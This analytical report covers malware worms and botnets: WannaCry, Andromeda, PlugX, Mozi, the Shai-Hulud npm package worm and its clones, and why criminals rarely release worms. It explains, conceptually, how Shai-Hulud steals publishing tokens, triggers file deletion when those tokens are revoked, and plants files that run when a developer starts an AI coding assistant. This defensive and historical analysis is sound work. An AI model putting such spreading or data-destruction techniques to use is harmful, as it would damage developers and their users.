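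Their simplest model assumes that WannaCry kept doubling every 1.2 hours and that nobody had installed the patch. Thirteen more hours would have produced 444 million infections and $3.9 trillion in damage. They reject this result, which exceeds even the roughly 400 million computers that ran a vulnerable version of Windows. The logistic equation, which accounts for the shrinking number of uninfected machines, gives about 205 million after the same time. That is still too many, because defenders would have been disconnecting and repairing computers throughout. Damage also does not grow in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest costs it less.

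Kryptos Logic, the company Hutchins worked for, claimed that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections. That figure includes repeated infections of the same machines, so the kill switch protected a smaller number of computers.

The $100 billion figure is based mainly on scenarios for a similar worm that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published in 2019. They put losses at $85 billion to $193 billion, with at least 30 million computers encrypted. In these scenarios the worm spreads between companies by email, which is slower than WannaCry's method, and Lloyd's did not fully explain how it calculated indirect losses. Two rough calculations from Ukrainian officials' statements give $25 billion and $408 billion. The $100 billion figure is therefore an informed judgement about the order of magnitude.

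It also applies to the computers of 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no WannaCry infections on Windows 10, its newest system at the time, and security software has since improved at detecting a computer that suddenly starts contacting thousands of others. For a worst-case worm today, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

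## Andromeda, PlugX and Mozi: infections left without their operators

WannaCry mostly stopped when an outsider registered one domain name. Other malware has kept running for years after its operators were arrested, lost their servers or stopped paying for them. The infected machines keep contacting the address in their code, and whoever obtains that address can count them. If the malware doesn't check who is sending its orders, the new owner can also command the machines or clean them. Spies took command of machines infected with Andromeda, and defenders cleaned machines infected with PlugX. Mozi had no central address to take over, and shutting most of it down required its creators' cryptographic key.

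### Andromeda's lapsed domain names

Andromeda was a common criminal botnet that stole passwords and delivered other malware. It was active by September 2011, and a takedown disrupted it in December 2017, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Turla Cyberspies Leveraged Other Hackers’ USB-Delivered Malware*. Many computers and USB sticks stayed infected, and five years later the security company Mandiant was still finding the malware in a wide range of industries.

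In December 2021 someone at a Ukrainian organization plugged in a USB stick carrying several old kinds of malware and double-clicked a file that looked like a folder. This installed a version of Andromeda at least eight years old, which began contacting its command domains. Researchers were using some of these domains as sinkholes, but others had expired, and in January 2022 somebody re-registered one of the expired domains. Little happened until 6 September, when the new controllers sent the machine a program that surveyed it and its network. Two days later they installed a back door and began collecting documents.

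Mandiant found that the same people had re-registered at least three of Andromeda's old domains. Several infected machines were contacting these domains, but Mandiant saw only one receive further malware, so the intruders seem to have chosen their victim carefully. They had not needed to break into any of the machines themselves.

Mandiant never saw one of the three domains in use, but it had high confidence that the group controlled it, because the domain pointed to the same server as another. Mandiant was less sure who the group was, and called the operation only "suspected" Turla, after an espionage group with links to the Russian government that had used the same tools before. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, concluded with medium confidence that Tomiris, a separate Russian-speaking group that probably cooperates with Turla, had taken over the Andromeda domains. It had found a very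 similar copy of the back door, with identical encryption keys, that Tomiris tried to install on a government target's machine that same month.

Microsoft attributes the Andromeda operation to Turla and interprets Kaspersky's case as Turla using Tomiris's back door. ESET's *Gamaredon X Turla collab* notes that Turla has a record of taking over other groups' infrastructure, so Turla is somewhat more likely to be responsible. Either way, the people using Andromeda's infections for espionage had no apparent connection to its makers.

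### The PlugX worm

Chinese espionage groups have used PlugX, a program for controlling computers remotely, since at least 2008. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda made a version that copies itself onto USB drives, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. The group aimed to take files from computers with no internet connection. The US government believes China's government paid the group to develop this version.

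*A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos) describes outbreaks of the worm in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and then in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. The copies contacted a single IP address. In September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia noticed that nothing was answering there and acquired the address for $7. They had expected a few thousand victims, but *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that their sinkhole received about 1,000 requests a second. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted it each day, and over six months the total reached 2.5 million, from more than 170 countries.

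As with Kimwolf, the daily count is the better estimate of size, but it misses infected computers that never go online, and the worm was designed to reach such computers.

PlugX probably spread much further than Mustang Panda needed. The group's known targets include European governments and shipping companies, Asian governments and Chinese dissidents, but the infected American machines included many home computers, according to the Justice Department. Sekoia observed that many of the worst-affected countries had Chinese investments on their coasts, which might point to a motive, but warned that the worm had had four years to spread everywhere. A USB worm spreads wherever people carry infected drives, and its authors cannot control where that is. Nobody has publicly explained why the group abandoned the address.

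The worm encrypted its traffic, but this gave no protection against a new owner of the server's address. Part of the key was in every copy of the malware, where researchers could read it, and the server supplied the rest. The copies could not check that the server belonged to Mustang Panda, so anyone who held the address or could intercept traffic to it could send them commands.

### Two ways to remove it

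PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, which the server can trigger with a single reply that is the same for every machine. But the command doesn't clean infected USB drives, which can reinfect the computer later. So Aimé and Meslay also wrote a small program, reusing some of PlugX's code, that the server could send to each machine. It cleaned the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time, deleted the files the worm had copied to the drive to steal, and moved the owner's files out of the folder where the worm had hidden them.

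This second method was more thorough, but it rearranged the contents of strangers' drives, and a mistake could have destroyed their documents. Neither method could reach an unplugged drive or an offline computer, which is why Aimé and Meslay called the worm "nearly unstoppable".

Either method would have altered computers around the world without their owners' permission, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. Each government could list the networks it wanted cleaned, and the sinkhole would answer any PlugX request from those networks with a removal command. The lists named networks rather than countries because some computers reach the internet through another country.

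The Paris prosecutor's office launched the clean-up on 18 July 2024, with Europol's help. Thirty-four countries asked for Sekoia's records of infected addresses, 22 expressed interest in removal and ten carried it out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. They mainly used the self-delete command because it carried less risk. By the end of the campaign, the sinkhole had sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses.

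That is about 6 percent of the number of addresses that had been contacting the sinkhole each day. In an updated report of December 2024, quoted by The Hacker News (2024), Sekoia said that the countries requesting removal were not the most infected ones and that some had listed only specific networks or addresses. Each address received almost eleven messages on average. Several computers may have shared an address, but drives were probably also reinfecting machines that the sinkhole had just cleaned.

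### The law on cleaning other people's computers

Until 2016, an American judge could generally authorize a search only within the judge's own district, although a botnet may have victims in every district. *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024) describes a 2015 case in which the FBI used a single warrant to put tracking software on the devices of more than 1,300 visitors to a child abuse website. Some defendants later successfully contested the charges because their devices had been outside the judge's district. In late 2016, a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure let one warrant cover any number of damaged computers if they were in at least five districts. Britain and France also expanded police hacking powers that year.

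The FBI had relied on the new rule before PlugX. In 2021 it sought a warrant covering computers infected with Emotet, a large criminal botnet, after foreign police had gained access to some of the botnet's servers (Newman, 2021, *Affidavit in Support of an Application*). Two months later the Justice Department applied to uninstall back doors that hackers had left on Microsoft Exchange email servers (Justice Department, 2021).

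A court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine consecutive PlugX warrants in August 2024. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth explains the procedure. When an infected computer contacted the French-held server, the server requested the computer's internet address and sent the self-delete command only if the computer was in the United States. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant did not allow agents to collect the contents of anyone's computer.

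The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, and the Justice Department announced the operation that month. The operation had removed the worm from about 4,258 American computers and networks. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, so most of them either had stopped contacting it by the time of the clean-up or were old addresses of the same machines. The number of machines cleaned each day stayed steady until mid-December. It should have fallen if the command was cleaning a fixed set of infected machines, so new or reinfected computers were probably still appearing.

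Owners learned of the clean-up only afterwards, through their internet providers. The FBI argued that earlier notice could have led the hackers to change the malware. This argument is weaker here than for an active botnet, because Mustang Panda had already lost the address it could have used to update these copies.

Wilde and Landi generally favour such operations but describe several unresolved problems. Rule 41 is a rule of procedure, and some legal scholars doubt that clean-ups would survive a court challenge unless Congress passes a law supporting them. Companies worry about their liability if a hasty repair breaks something, and owners may neglect updates if they expect the police to clean up for them. Entering computers abroad can also violate another state's sovereignty. Sekoia's arrangement avoided most of that problem because each government consented for its own networks, but it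 did not remove the worm where a government did not respond.

### Mozi's signed shutdown

Mozi, which appeared in September 2019, infected routers, cameras and video recorders through weak passwords and known flaws. Each infected device kept a list of up to 128 others and exchanged instructions with them over BitTorrent's file-sharing network instead of using a command server. Each device also held a copy of the malware to pass on to new victims. According to The Record, Mozi infected more than 1.5 million devices, and China arrested its creators in 2021. The botnet kept running for two more years.

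Mozi's activity then collapsed, in India on 8 August 2023 and in China eight days later. ESET's *Who killed Mozi?* attributes this to an update someone sent through the botnet's own network. The update stopped the malware, replaced it with a program that survived restarts, and blocked several ports that others could have used to get into the device. ESET found the message that delivered the update only on 27 September, so the link to the earlier collapse is an inference, though a convincing one.

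The message carried a valid signature. Mozi's creators signed its instructions with a private key, and infected devices could verify the signature without having that key. In practice, nobody can forge such a signature without the key, so the sender either had it or had help from someone who did. The update also closely resembled Mozi's original source code.

ESET named two possible senders: Mozi's creators, or Chinese police who had enlisted or forced the creators' cooperation. The arrests make police involvement plausible, since investigators may have obtained the key along with the suspects' computers. Someone else could have stolen the key, but a thief would more likely have used the botnet than destroyed it. The arrests may not have stopped all work on Mozi. The newest flaw it exploits was added to the public catalogue of software flaws in 2022, although Mozi's developers may have known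 about it earlier.

Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen's *MoZombie* counted an average of 12,501 Mozi-infected devices a day in 2025, although many reports had described the botnet as dead. An earlier study had found about 17,000 in 2022. *MoZombie* found no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, so nobody seemed to be running it.

These were mostly not old infections that the update had missed. Half of all infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the mean was 49 hours, so the botnet was constantly replacing its losses. The growth equation used earlier for worms can include this. If a share r of infected devices drops out each hour, the infected share a of all vulnerable devices changes at the rate

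da/dt = K · a · (1 − a) − r · a,

and settles at 1 − r/K, however many devices start out infected. Suppose that K is twice r, so that half of the vulnerable devices have the worm at any time. If an update removes nine tenths of the copies and changes nothing else, the infected share falls to 5 percent. With infections lasting 49 hours on average, it is back at 45 percent about nine days later.

Mozi's update closed ports on the devices it reached, but people keep connecting vulnerable equipment. At one Pakistani provider, the number of infected addresses rose from four to 1,014 around September 2025. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old devices had newly come online there.

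### Who could still stop the code

Whether anyone could stop these botnets depended on how each copy checked its commands. Copies of Andromeda and PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled the address they contacted. The same weakness let spies into a Ukrainian organization and let the French police clean computers in ten countries. Defenders acquired the PlugX address first, for $7, but they have to keep such an address for as long as infected machines contact it. Mozi's copies checked commands for a digital signature, which prevented outsiders from hijacking the botnet but also from cleaning it, as Conficker's signature check had done with its remaining infections. Only someone with the private key could send the 2023 update that shut Mozi down, and the same person could presumably bring it back.

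Mohammed and colleagues suggest a way to disrupt the botnet without the key. Infected devices accept each other's lists of peers without checking them, so defenders could fill the lists with false entries until the devices lost contact. Removing a few well-connected devices might also work, since 97 percent of the others had listed at least one of the same 710 devices. Breaking contact would make the botnet hard to revive, but it would probably not end the infections, because each device carries its own copy of the malware and can spread it without orders.

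## Shai-Hulud: a worm in software packages whose authors gave it away

In May 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP published the source code of a worm called Shai-Hulud, told strangers to put in their own keys, and offered a prize for the biggest attack. Mozi's creators, by contrast, had locked outsiders out of their botnet. Shai-Hulud had been spreading since September 2025 through packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own software. Parts of the early attacks went wrong in ways the operators probably did not plan, but TeamPCP released the code deliberately.

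### How a worm spreads through packages

Programmers get most packages from a registry, a public site that stores and delivers them automatically. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, while Python has PyPI and Ruby has RubyGems. A package usually depends on others, which the installer also fetches. Many companies run build servers that download new versions without human supervision. A package can contain a script that runs as soon as someone installs it.

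To publish a new version, a developer logs in to the registry with a token, which works like a password. Shai-Hulud steals these tokens. According to Unit 42, the worm searches a newly infected computer for credentials, logs in to npm as the developer, adds itself to the other packages the developer maintains, and publishes the infected versions. People who install those versions become the next victims. The worm also steals keys to cloud services and to GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their source code in project folders called repositories.

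Shai-Hulud mostly uses the package registry in the ordinary way, but with stolen credentials, whereas WannaCry needed a flaw in Windows. This limits Shai-Hulud's spread, because an infected computer can pass the worm on only if it holds credentials for publishing packages, and other people must then install the new version before anyone removes it. However, one stolen token may allow the worm to publish dozens of packages, and one popular package may reach thousands of developers.

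### The attacks of 2025

By 16 September 2025 the worm had infected at least 187 npm packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). It put the stolen secrets in a public repository that it created in each victim's GitHub account and named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. *Shai-Hulud*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the worm had encoded the secrets without encrypting them, so anyone who came across the repository could read them. The worm also made private repositories public. The security firm Socket found more than 700 of these, according to SecurityWeek.

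The operators must have expected the secrets to be public, since they wrote the code that published them. Using the victims' accounts saved them from needing a server that defenders could have seized, but it also let rival criminals take the same secrets and made the theft easy for victims to notice.

A second collection method failed, apparently because the operators made a mistake. The worm sent secrets to an address at a free web service that accepted only 100 messages in total. Wiz found that the service had shut the address down for excessive activity. The operators then received nothing more by this route, though the secrets remained visible in logs on GitHub. A worm that attacks every repository it can reach will soon send more than 100 messages, so the operators had either expected a much smaller outbreak or not checked the limit.

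The second wave began on 24 November 2025, about two weeks before npm was due to cancel an old type of token, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). The operators may have wanted to use those tokens while they still worked. The security company Datadog counted 796 infected packages with more than 20 million downloads a week, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The download figure reflects the packages' normal popularity, and the number of infected computers was certainly much smaller. The worm again published what it stole, an estimated 400,000 secrets across 30,000 repositories, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman*.

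This version spread without a central command server, so defenders had no server to seize and the operators had no obvious way to call the worm back. Somebody deliberately programmed it to shred the files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. A computer whose defences blocked the worm's other functions could therefore suffer the most damage. It is unclear how many computers lost files.

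### The attack of May 2026

The worm returned in April 2026 in packages from the password manager Bitwarden and the software company SAP. The largest attack in this series began on 11 May with TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* explains that the attackers planted code in temporary files that TanStack's automated release system reused. Eight hours later, a maintainer approved a legitimate change, and the release system ran the planted code. The worm then obtained publishing permission from npm itself, so the attackers did not have to steal a developer's token.

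The attack reached 172 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath, according to the threat-monitoring company Dataminr. That is fewer than in November, but these packages were much more popular, with a cumulative total of 518 million downloads by Dataminr's count. SecurityBrief reports that the security company NCC Group gives 518 million as a weekly figure and counts about 404 infected versions.

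The new worm encrypted the data it stole and first tried to send it to the operators' own server. Only if that failed did it post the data to public GitHub repositories, where the main files could be read only with the operators' private key. These changes largely stopped outsiders from taking the stolen secrets, as anyone could in 2025.

The operators also added a threat to delete victims' files. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) describes a background program, installed on some victims' computers, that checks every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still works. If someone has revoked the token, the program deletes the user's home folder. The program switches itself off after 24 hours. Dataminr reports that this version no longer had such a feature, but Datadog found it in the source code, and Akamai also describes it.

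The operators gave up some control over the effects of this program. They decided what it would do, but a victim or GitHub could trigger the program by taking the most obvious step to stop the theft. The worm left a warning on GitHub, which a hurried administrator could easily miss.

### Was one group behind all the attacks?

TeamPCP claimed the May attack, and NCC Group links the 2026 worm to TeamPCP with high confidence. Sources disagree on whether TeamPCP also ran the 2025 attacks. Akamai describes an operation that had lasted eight months by May, which would include the first wave. But the hosts of a podcast by OpenSourceMalware, a project that tracks malicious packages, said that TeamPCP had no connection to the original campaign.

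The technical evidence mostly concerns 2026. Datadog checked the published code for 22 techniques that researchers had attributed to TeamPCP and found 19, but the reports it used covered attacks from March 2026 onward. Similarities to the 2025 worm are weaker evidence, because every infected package contained a copy that a newcomer could have downloaded, studied and imitated. Even in the first wave, Wiz noticed that one version looked AI-generated and another did not, and suspected that the worm's makers had copied the second from somewhere else.

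TeamPCP's loose structure also makes it hard to say who was responsible. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the group was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a crew with a single operator. Its self-described spokesperson, who called himself Ellis, said he had stopped committing crimes for the group in March 2026 and that someone else had taken over. If that is true, Ellis, whom many regarded as the leader, did not decide to release the code. TeamPCP almost certainly carried out the May attack, but it remains uncertain who was responsible for the 2025 attacks.

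### The code release

On 12 May 2026, a day after the attack on TanStack began, the worm's source code appeared on GitHub under several accounts that TeamPCP had probably stolen. The accompanying message, which ReversingLabs reproduces, was titled "Open Sourcing The Carnage". It said the worm was "vibe coded", meaning written largely by AI, and told readers to "Change keys and C2 [the command server] as needed". OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* calls the repository a full instruction manual.

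GitHub soon removed the code, but other users had already copied it. One account had proposed an addition that would let the worm run on another operating system. OX Security suspected, on thin evidence, that the account's owner belonged to TeamPCP, mainly because both were fond of cats.

At the same time, TeamPCP announced a contest together with a site using the name of BreachForums, a well-known criminal forum. The prize was $1,000 in the cryptocurrency Monero for the largest attack with the worm, measured by downloads of the infected packages, which favored attacks on the most popular ones. Risky Bulletin's *Shai-Hulud goes open-source* gives the prize as $10,000, but Dataminr and KrebsOnSecurity report the lower figure. TeamPCP called the prize a "participation trophy" and promised to pay much more for useful access to companies' systems.

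### The first clones and Miasma

The first clone appeared within days. SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge* reports that someone published four malicious npm packages. One contained the worm and was named after a legitimate package, with a misspelling. Another added infected computers to a botnet for flooding websites with traffic. The four packages together had about 2,600 downloads a week, so the attack was small. Phoenix Security could tell that the clone was not TeamPCP's own work because its code was not disguised, whereas TeamPCP used two heavy layers of disguise.

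A much more serious clone, Miasma, hit the software company Red Hat around 1 June. Masiero reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud clone Miasma targets Red Hat* that the attackers published three infected versions of each of 32 packages, 96 in all, in three waves. The packages had nearly ten million downloads between them, according to SecurityWeek. Miasma's makers had replaced the worm's references to *Dune* with references to Greek mythology. Aikido, a security company that detected the attack, could not identify them because anyone could by then have used the worm's code. NCC Group also counts Hades, which attacked Python packages on PyPI, among the worm's offshoots.

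### Arrests and later variants

In August 2026, a variant called ChainDrop hit more than 400 npm packages with two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, puts the count at over 1,300. Either count would make it one of the largest attacks in the series.

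Australian police arrested two men in Perth on 26 August and charged them with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were principal members of TeamPCP. Investigators estimate that the group's attacks compromised more than 1,000 organizations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Cleanup worldwide cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Ellis told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned about $20,000 in total.

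The arrests did not stop the worm. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in early September Aikido found an old version in four new npm releases. Researchers had already documented this version, which had not appeared for 111 days, but it still got past npm's malware scanning. In October someone put the worm in the official Tensorlake package on npm. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) warns that revoking a stolen key could again cause the malware to destroy files.

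Pandya (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem* that a descendant with the same threat appeared in a Ruby package in November. It also tampered with AI coding tools, as TeamPCP's version had by planting files that ran when a developer started an AI coding assistant. By then, Trent (2026) was describing such attacks as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

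### Why TeamPCP gave the worm away

The instructions and the contest show that the release was deliberate. One possible motive is concealment, as with Mirai's code release in 2016. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo argued that later attacks could no longer be traced to TeamPCP with certainty. Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* adopts this view in its headline. Risky Bulletin called the plan plausible but unlikely to work, because the group had already left too many traces.

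Events have mostly supported Risky Bulletin. The release made new attacks harder to attribute, as Miasma shows, but it could not erase evidence of what members had done earlier. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Flare traced one suspect through an old alias, a reused password and a public profile that listed the domain of the worm's command server, none of which depended on who had a copy of the source code.

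Dataminr reports that TeamPCP also called the contest a recruiting opportunity and intended to buy all the worthwhile access that participants obtained. Participants would take the risk of breaking in, and TeamPCP could resell the access to its ransomware and extortion partners. Ransomware groups also use outside helpers but normally decide who gets their tools, as one researcher told ReversingLabs. TeamPCP gave up that control and relied on paying participants for access to profit from their break-ins.

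The published code could also benefit the group because, by default, it sent stolen data to TeamPCP's server and encrypted it with TeamPCP's key. Anyone who used it unchanged would have been stealing for TeamPCP and unable to read the data. If TeamPCP's server went down, the copies would look for a new address and accept it only if TeamPCP had signed it. But the group told users to change these settings, and the first known copier did. *Shai-Hulud worm copycats emerge after source code leak* (Paganini, 2026) quotes OX Security's finding that he changed almost nothing else. His stolen data went to his own server, so TeamPCP would have had to buy it.

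### Did TeamPCP lose control?

TeamPCP willingly gave up exclusive control of the worm. It could not then choose whom the clones attacked, control what happened to the stolen data, or stop the attacks. TeamPCP's version shut down on computers set to Russian, probably to avoid trouble with authorities there, but anyone could delete that check. Whoever released the code must have understood this loss of control in general terms, because the contest invited strangers to do as much damage as possible. They could not have predicted Miasma or ChainDrop in particular, but they released the code to encourage attacks of that kind.

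It is less clear whether they considered the consequences for themselves. The attacks led registries to introduce protections that make TeamPCP's methods less effective. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, has called the worm the "best thing to happen to supply chain security" for this reason. Brian Krebs, who interviewed Ellis over several weeks, got no sense that Ellis appreciated the scale of the disruption. Eriksen thinks AI has made such careless attackers more common, because language models let them run large campaigns before they have learned to be careful. This may explain TeamPCP's behavior, though such recklessness is much older than language models, as the Morris worm shows.

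The group did suffer some losses it had not chosen. In Risky Business' *Brian Krebs on TeamPCP Arrests* (2026), Krebs says a TeamPCP member invited someone from ShinyHunters, another extortion group, who then copied and leaked TeamPCP's internal conversations and stolen data. Police and researchers received copies. Hive Security, a little-known blog, reports that in April 2026 a rival worm began removing TeamPCP's malware from infected systems and stealing the same credentials. If so, TeamPCP had lost exclusive control of some victims' machines before it published the code, as Mirai's operators did when they lost devices to each other.

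### What registries and code hosts could stop

Shai-Hulud depends on central services in a way the other worms did not. Blocking Conficker took worldwide cooperation, but npm can withdraw an infected package for everyone at once. GitHub, which Microsoft owns along with npm, can delete the repositories where the worm leaves stolen data. These companies therefore have more control over stopping the worm than its operators do. After the attack on Red Hat, no infected versions remained in circulation.

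Removing infected packages fast enough can stop the worm. In the growth equation with losses used for Mozi, the worm dies out if r, the rate of removal, is greater than K, the rate of new infections. Suppose that each infected package leads to one more every four hours while it is available. If npm removes infected versions after six hours on average, each package infects an average of 1.5 others and the worm grows. If npm takes three hours, the average falls to 0.75 and the worm dies out.

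Delaying installation reduces K. In late July 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity, GitHub introduced a three-day waiting period in Dependabot, its tool for fetching new versions of packages automatically. Other registries and tools added similar options that year. If someone finds an infected version within three days, users who wait never install it. But someone still has to find it, and with more users waiting, there will be fewer early victims to raise the alarm.

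Checking packages before people install them has been less reliable. Scanning missed the old version that got through in September. Registries also attach to some packages a certificate that shows which release system built them. The infected packages from TanStack and Red Hat carried valid certificates because the attackers had used those projects' real release systems. Hackread's *Miasma Malware Hits 32 Red Hat Packages via Compromised GitHub Account* explains that the certificates made the infected Red Hat versions look authentic to security scanners.

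Withdrawing a package also leaves the worm on computers that have already installed it. Akamai found that some of the worm's files remain after a developer uninstalls the package and run again when the developer opens a code editor. Some companies use their own infected packages internally, so restoring a cleaned system can reinfect it. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes such cases from the security firm Sygnia, which advises victims to rebuild their release systems from trusted sources.

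Stolen credentials are a bigger problem, because they work for anyone who has them until someone cancels them. In February 2026 TeamPCP stole a token from Aqua Security, which makes the popular security scanner Trivy. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some, and on 19 March the group used its remaining access to publish an infected version of the scanner. Cancelling every stolen credential at once would be safer, but on some computers it would cause the worm to carry out its threat to delete files. Datadog therefore advises victims to disable the program that watches the token before they cancel the token, which gives the attackers more time to use it.

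GitHub could do even less about the source code. By 15 May, according to Dataminr, the only known download left was TeamPCP's own on the BreachForums site, but nobody could recall the copies people had already made. Each registry also controls only its own packages, so npm could do nothing about Hades on PyPI or the November descendant in Ruby.

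## Why professional criminals rarely release worms

TeamPCP offered strangers a prize for spreading its worm, but most organized criminals are more careful. Ransomware gangs usually break into chosen companies, although a worm like WannaCry can reach hundreds of thousands of computers in a day. They may lack the skill to build such a worm, or they may think releasing one would hurt their business. Better tools would remove only the first obstacle. Halstead and Righetti look for evidence of both explanations in the history of major worms and in a small survey.

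### Seventeen major worms

Their list of past worms comes from the dataset in *Perception Shapes Reality* (Johansmeyer, 2024), a study of cyber insurance. Tom Johansmeyer collected cyberattacks since 1998 that hit many companies and, according to at least one public source, caused at least $800 million in damage. He explains in The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* that he chose this threshold because a $1 billion minimum would have excluded two of his 21 events.

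Seventeen of the 21 events were worms. Thirteen of these appeared between 1999 and 2004, and most of those spread by email. The other four were Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Johansmeyer told War on the Rocks that he had since added four events, MOVEit, CDK, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike, which together cost $8 billion to $10 billion. None was a worm. In the first three, criminals broke into systems directly, and the fourth was a faulty software update.

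Lone hackers wrote at least three of the 13 early worms and may have written another five. Organized groups released at least three of the 17 worms: Storm Worm, Conficker and Yaha, which Indian hackers used against Pakistani websites in 2003. None of those three destroyed data. Only four of the 17 could wipe, encrypt or corrupt a victim's files. Individuals probably wrote two of those four, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, and the other two were the state worms of 2017.

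### Bad damage figures, a more credible trend

Johansmeyer's dataset puts the damage from the email worms SoBig and MyDoom at $65 billion and $67 billion. Halstead and Righetti do not believe these figures, and Johansmeyer himself doubts them. Estimates for SoBig presented at a 2003 congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer took the highest figure available for each event to show that, even on generous estimates, cyber risk is smaller than many people think. In *Rewriting History* (2026), he still has to rely on public estimates.

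Many of the largest early damage estimates came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret and could attract customers with alarming numbers. Its data imply that the damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organizations, run with the FBI, found that losses grew 1.6-fold.

Halstead and Righetti still trust the fall in the number of worms, partly because they see no reason why the exaggeration would have changed over time. But Mi2g's exaggeration evidently did change, and a worm enters the dataset only if somebody claimed it did at least $800 million in damage, so inflated claims would have let in more early worms than late ones. The 17 worms in the dataset include Mimail, which had about 21,000 infections, but not Mirai, which had 600,000 at its peak.

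Infection counts are better evidence of the decline. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million computers, Klez about 7 million and SirCam more than 2 million, all in 2000 and 2001. No lone hacker is known to have released a worm of that size in the years after 2004. So the decline in large worms on ordinary computers was probably real, even if the dataset overstates it.

### Worms became harder to build

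Lone hackers stopped writing worms, which is the best sign that worms became harder to write. Many of these hackers had wanted to prove their skill or cause disruption, and nothing suggests that people with those motives became rare.

Microsoft made changes explicitly in response to the early worms. It introduced a spam filter in 2003 that caught more than 90 percent of unwanted email a year later. It also began to publish patches on a regular schedule, and after it changed the update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with current software rose from 5 to 90 percent. ILOVEYOU took two weeks to write, but malware has since become more work, according to a 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues. The study estimated that the average piece of malware took about one person-month to write in 2000 and ten in 2018.

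Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle today is the need for what they call an elite exploit, one that works on more than ten million machines, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker an administrator's powers. EternalBlue, the leaked tool behind WannaCry and NotPetya, was one, and NSA analysts had spent nearly a year on it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that developing such an exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million, while brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million.

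That price may give criminals a reason other than fear to hold back. Anyone who can write such an exploit can sell it, but using it in a worm would expose the flaw and prompt a patch. Halstead and Righetti make a similar point about states, which may prefer to save their exploits for espionage.

### Reasons to hold back

Organized criminals also have reasons not to release worms they could build. A worm that damages computers in dozens of countries puts pressure on police everywhere, and it may also infect the country that shelters its makers. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after their attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. That attack was targeted, and a gang that released a worm would have even less control over whom it angered. BlackMatter, another ransomware gang, avoided certain sectors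 altogether to reduce this risk.

Worms also make ransoms harder to collect. Gangs often negotiate at length with a victim, which is worthwhile for one rich company but not for thousands of small ones. North Korea earned little from the WannaCry worm, but in targeted attacks it stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and, in 2025, up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

A worm's operators could avoid negotiating with each victim by charging everyone the same price. In the mildest of Lloyd's worm scenarios, a worm encrypts 30 million computers and demands $700 for each. Victims pay for 4 percent of them, making 1.2 million payments worth $840 million. WannaCry's broken payment system could not have handled that many payments, but a better one might. The financial case against worms therefore depends mostly on what would happen to the gang afterwards. Total losses in the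 same scenario are $85 billion, and few governments would protect a gang that had caused them.

### Evidence that could separate inability from restraint

A public leak of an elite exploit is the closest thing to an experiment on why criminals rarely release worms, because it gives everyone the part that is hardest to build. If only a lack of skill holds criminals back, some should release destructive worms after the leak, whereas even able groups should keep to attacks they can direct if they are holding back by choice.

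After EternalBlue leaked, two states used it in major worms and no criminal gang did. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the gangs had only about three months before patching made the exploit much less useful. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a team of ten experienced hackers would have a one in three chance of completing the rest of such a worm in a year.

EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the NSA's hacking tools leaked, used seven of them, compared with WannaCry's two. It carried nothing destructive, and its author shut it down within a few weeks, after the press noticed it. Nobody knows who the author was or whether he had help, so this is a single case of apparent restraint by someone who may not have been a professional criminal.

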